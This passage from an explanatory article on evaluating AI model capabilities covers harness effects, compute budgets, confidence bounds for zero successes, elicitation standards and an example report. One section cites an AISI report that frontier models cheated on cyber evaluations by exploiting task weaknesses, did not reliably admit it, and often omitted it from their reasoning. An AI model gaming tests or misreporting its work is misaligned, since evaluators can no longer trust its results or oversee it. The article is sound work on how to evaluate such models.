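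The score also depends heavily on the scaffold, or harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses two. The Standard harness keeps the observations and the model's visible replies, and drops the oldest turns when the context window fills. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and summarises old turns instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

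An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it brought Sol's score to 38.3%. With the change, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

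Astra scored about 50 points higher than Sol with the Standard harness (62.7% against about 13%) and about 62 points higher with the fuller one. These gaps may not come from the model upgrade alone. OpenAI tested Sol with its own harness, while ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, so the games may have differed as well. It is safer to conclude that both models' scores with the poorer harness greatly understated what they could do.

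Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which part of the harness matters. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The Standard harness invites the model to repeat anything it wants to remember in its replies, and the Provider Adapter does not, so he varied this invitation too:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Share of the 63-point gap recovered |
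|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | No | Yes (Provider Adapter) | 100% |

Without the invitation, keeping the earlier reasoning accounted for 57% of the gap, or about 36 points. With the invitation, summaries alone came within about 9 points of the Provider Adapter. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore provide much of the same benefit, like the upgrade and the checking in the bank example. Lencevicius counted only one run of each version on each game, so the shares are rough.

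He also built a simpler test, in which a model needs a fact that appeared earlier. The low-cost model gpt-6-luna answered correctly in all 200 episodes when it had the full history. When the software kept only recent turns and the model couldn't look the fact up again, it answered correctly in 15, about as many as it would by guessing. A new model with a longer context window could show the same gain without reasoning any better.

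### Equal budgets and shared notes

A newer model may succeed because it spends more computation on each answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, which covered one of the first reasoning models, noted that scores alone no longer show which system is more capable once the amount of computation can vary. The evaluator should test both models with several computation budgets and compare how their scores change. If the new model leads only when it can reason for ten times as long, the gain may come mostly from the extra reasoning.

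Budgets can be hard to match. In Lencevicius's test, dropping old turns cut tokens by 10% to 16% but made the runs about three to four times as expensive, because the provider charges much less for text it has recently processed. Matching the runs by tokens would therefore have left their costs unequal. In Pokémon, a step can contain one button press or many. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts game frames instead. Three models all won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,000 and Grok 4.6 477,000.

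Budgets also matter when an evaluator tests a better harness, because trying improvements takes extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) controls for this on ARC-AGI-3 with an agent that keeps the same harness but continues playing and revising its strategy until its budget runs out. If changing the harness improves results beyond this control, repeated attempts alone can't explain the gain.

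Hallucination needs to be measured separately from the score. The reading test described earlier does this, as long as both models read the same fixed record, so that neither benefits from having written a tidier one. If the old model misreports 12 verdicts in 100 and the new one misreports 2, fewer hallucinations could plausibly explain part of the improvement. If both misreport 12, the new model must have improved in some other way.

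A model's hallucination rate can change without any change in its abilities. When the fact was gone, gpt-6-luna chose one of the ten possible answers in 387 of 400 episodes and was nearly always wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose one. Neither model could recover the fact, and they differed only in whether they guessed. If they had been two versions of the same model, an evaluator might have mistaken the drop in false answers for an improvement in memory.

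Swapping notes between models can help an evaluator distinguish the ability to write good notes from the ability to use them. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an experiment in which researchers gave two other models the notes Gemini 3.1 Pro had built up while playing. Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose by 84.5%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell by 18.1%. A bad result with borrowed notes can therefore mean that the notes don't suit the model, so the evaluator should also run each model with its own notes.

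### What outsiders cannot test

These methods vary the conditions around the model, so they can't show whether size, data or post-training produced an improvement. That requires comparing models that differ in only one of these. A developer can approximate this comparison by running the bank test on checkpoints saved before and after each stage of training. If the model starts reading verdicts accurately after one stage but starts learning from them only after a later one, better reading was not enough to produce the learning. A single stage can still change several skills, so this test narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle which is correct.

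Outsiders rarely have checkpoints of closed models, and often don't know a model's size or what it was trained on. They may not be able to fine-tune it, in which case they can't give both models equal practice. They see only the reasoning the company chooses to show, in the form it chooses, and can't always tell which model answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but an evaluator who missed the notice would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

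Outsiders can still run the old and new models through the same scaffold, with the same records and budgets, as long as the company offers both. Once it withdraws the old model, they can no longer collect any missing results for it.

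## Reporting that a model lacks an ability

At some point the evaluator at the bank has to stop testing and report a result. Failed tests never make a missing ability certain, but failure under many conditions is much better evidence than one failed run, and the wording of the report can show how much the evaluator tried:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model did not show the ability under these conditions | A correctly scored test and a description of its settings |
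| The model did not show the ability on a test that can detect it | All of the above, plus a baseline, a ceiling, enough runs and a positive control |
| The model did not show the ability after the evaluator corrected the suspected obstacles | All of the above, plus repair tests, both separately and together, with prompts chosen on separate data |
| The ability was absent under every condition tried, including fine-tuning, while a positive control passed | All of the above, plus fine-tuning that also brings out the ability in a model known to have it |

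A positive control is a model already known to have the ability, which the evaluator runs to check that the test can detect it. For the bank, the control could be a newer model that learns from the same kind of record. Fine-tuning needs its own control, such as one of the password-locked models described earlier.

The original test of two hundred queries supports only the narrowest of these conclusions. That conclusion may be enough for a bank that will use the model exactly as it was tested. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs the strongest conclusion, because attackers won't limit themselves to the evaluator's test conditions.

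### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the model learns in none of *n* independent runs. If its true chance of learning in each run is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
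| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all *n* runs fail and *n* is above about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate. For a hundred failures, that bound is about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, so a hundred failures offer little reassurance if an attacker can make another hundred attempts.

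The formula accounts only for chance under the conditions tested. If all hundred runs used the same misleading prompt, the true rate with a better one could be far above 3%. A hundred attempts at one task also provide little evidence about other tasks.

Splitting test items to avoid overfitting can leave too few for strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for initial exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final score. With a hundred items, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final test. Failing all 20 is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and failing all 30 with a rate of up to 10%. An evaluator who expects to report a missing ability should therefore keep more items for the final test.

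### How much elicitation is enough

Repeating a test doesn't show whether a better prompt or tool would have helped. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, see no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough to find one. They aim to match the effort of a motivated attacker, and think that doing more is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways.

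*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets a similar minimum. It defines under-elicitation as less effort than the attacker in question could foreseeably make. It also defines a stricter standard, "SOTA elicitation", which uses the best methods currently known for fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding.

However, attackers' effort is hard to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 75% for linking its elicitation to attackers' resources, but noted that the developer had not stated its assumptions about those resources. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, including that their elicitation was adequate. They add that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well.

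Attackers may also have more time than evaluators. Shah and colleagues themselves warn that someone may discover a new technique after a model's release, and they cite work that improved results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times with tools, chains of thought and other techniques. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Matching an attacker's effort may therefore be infeasible for an outside evaluator, rather than too conservative.

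Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state their level of access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers, and white-box access includes the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. An evaluator who has no way to fine-tune the model can't reach the strongest conclusion in the table above. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent an evaluator from doing enough runs to get a useful bound.

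In the bank's case, a sensible standard is the effort its own engineers would put into making the model work, since no attacker is involved.

### METR's stopping rule

METR (2024) published elicitation guidelines with a definite stopping point. Evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing. They then study its failures on a set of development tasks and divide them into three kinds, which they treat differently in the final test:

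| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix on nearly all tasks | The software cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model struggles to use information from earlier in the prompt | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development tasks |
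| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it during the test, or fix it on the development tasks and count any that remain as failures |

Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

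METR treats a hallucination as spurious if the model habitually invents one specific thing, such as a tool that doesn't exist, and as a trade-off if the model guesses instead of looking something up. At the bank, a model that always reports its latest answer as accepted seems to have a specific habit, while one that misreports all kinds of verdicts may have a real difficulty using its record.

Even when a hallucination is spurious, the evaluator at the bank should not count the run as a success, because the model might have failed to learn even with an accurate record, as model C did in the earlier example. The repair test checks for this by correcting the false statement and letting the run continue, which METR also allows.

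At the end of an evaluation, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could find one by trying a hundred strategies. Ideally, another team does try, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with what the evaluators projected.

### Safety margins

METR also asks evaluators to declare that their safety margin is sufficient. The margin allows for increases in the measured result that might come from further elicitation, larger models or the passage of time. Shah and colleagues describe a related practice. Developers can't test constantly, so they set a buffer, measured in months or "effective compute", and choose a test result that would show the model is that far from a dangerous threshold.

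Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model could succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time, and expects better elicitation to raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If the model fails all 20 runs of a test, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, or 24% with better elicitation, so the developer can't rule out that the model would cross the threshold. If it fails all 100 runs of a longer test, those figures fall to 3% and 13%, which are below the threshold. The 10 points would be a guess unless the developer had measured how much later elicitation improved the scores of earlier models.

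*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more a model could do with further engineering. An evaluator can gather some evidence of this by recording the score after each round of elicitation. If four rounds add 12, 4, 1 and 0 points, a fifth round of the same kind will probably add little. A different technique might still add a lot, as in the bandit experiments, where GPT-4 needed several prompt changes at once.

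The report also needs to state how much computation the model was allowed. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the usual limits on agents' computation changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A failure under one limit is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail under a higher one.

### AISI's checklist

AISI's checklist, summarised in the 2025 post on its elicitation protocol, is mainly about running elicitation experiments well. Under scientific rigour, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test material out of the data they use for tuning, and allow for differences between the test material and the tuning data.

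Researchers share knowledge within the institute by using consistent formats and reporting negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. According to the section on craftsmanship, which covers prompts and scaffolds, researchers should fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought reasoning.

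The word "exhaust" is the closest thing to a stopping rule in the summary, but nobody can try every prompt. METR's rule is easier to check because another person can read the failed runs and see whether the evaluators dealt with the main causes.

The Network's guidance draws on AISI's protocol and adds detail about record-keeping. Evaluators should log every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and explain their final choice. They should also record the provider, because providers can serve the same model with different context limits or in a degraded form. A quick comparison with published scores can reveal such a problem before the evaluator mistakes it for a missing ability.

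### When elicitation goes too far

An evaluator can overestimate a model by giving it help that does the learning for it. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that treating real failures as spurious can also lead to overestimates.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a weakness in a difficult task or its environment may seem to have solved the task. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chains of thought.

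Cheating in a control run can weaken a negative report. If the newer model at the bank passes by finding a file of correct answers, its success doesn't show that the test can detect learning. So the evaluator should check successful runs as carefully as failed ones.

Evaluators could misuse this check by dismissing successes they don't want. To limit this, METR recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if a new test with people shows that the task is much easier than first measured.

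### How published studies report their tests

*Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026 and later revised, examined how well researchers describe the models they test. The audit searched a database of academic work from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records that mentioned language models. A language model then selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model in medicine, law, coding, education, science or another applied field. Two people labelled a sample to check its work. The audit could read the full text of 4,766 papers, which often left out basic information:

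| Information | Share of full texts that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

None of the 84 law papers gave every setting. The audit's 95% interval for the share that do extends to 4.37%, slightly above the 3.5% from the earlier formula, because the audit used a two-sided method.

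Papers name the model more often than they describe its settings. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that 67.8% of records naming a model also gave a version or similar identifying detail, but among randomised trials only half did.

*Frontier Lag* also compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the strongest model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that index. The lag grew by about four points a year.

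The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't say when they tested the model. For those papers, the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52 points. The lag was positive in every version, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

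In papers from early 2026, the strongest model was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that in medical research, the average time between a model's release and the study's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median for randomised trials was 21 months.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the greater age of the models in trials mainly to the choice of model. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. The trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies, but there were only 22 of them. A model is also more likely to be discontinued before publication if the trial is slow, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of model choice from that of the time the research took.

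An old result can still be correct about the model tested, but generalising from it is a problem. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were not significantly further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. But a single newer model that succeeds makes a negative claim about AI in general false, without affecting a claim about a named version tested on a given date.

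### An example report

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests. It treats three items as essential: the exact model version, the kind of claim (for example, about the best available models or about one cheaper version), and whether reasoning was on. The invented report below covers the main items and adds the controls and repair tests needed to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

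| Item | Report on the bank's model |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model learn to sort bank queries from one-word verdicts on its own answers? |
| Model and access | Example Model 4, version of 1 October 2026, through the company's paid service; black-box access |
| Scope | This version only, not the company's strongest model |
| Dates | 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Settings | Reasoning on, at medium effort; default randomness; no tools; the full record fits in the context window |
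| Task | 77 arbitrary labels, new in each run, with one correct example of each; 1,000 queries with verdicts per run; 500 separate test queries |
| Definition of learning, fixed in advance | Accuracy on the test queries rises by at least 10 percentage points during the run |
| Elicitation | 12 prompts and 3 record formats, compared on separate queries; the best combination went into the final runs |
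| Baseline and ceiling | 44% before any verdicts; 84% with correct worked examples |
| Control without verdicts | 45% at the end of the run |
| Positive control | A newer model met the definition of learning in 10 of 10 runs, and its transcripts showed no cheating |
| Suspected obstacle: false statements about the record | The model misreported 11 of 200 verdicts; correcting these statements added 1 point, as did a sham correction |
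| Suspected obstacle: long record | Showing only the 20 most similar entries added 1 point |
| Final result, with both corrections together | 0 of 20 runs met the definition of learning; average final accuracy was 46% |
| Uncertainty | The result is compatible with learning in up to 14% of such runs (95% confidence) |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, fuller verbal feedback, tools, higher reasoning effort |
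| Conclusion | This version did not show that it could learn from one-word verdicts, even after the evaluator corrected two suspected obstacles. It may still have an ability that fine-tuning or another untested method would bring out. |
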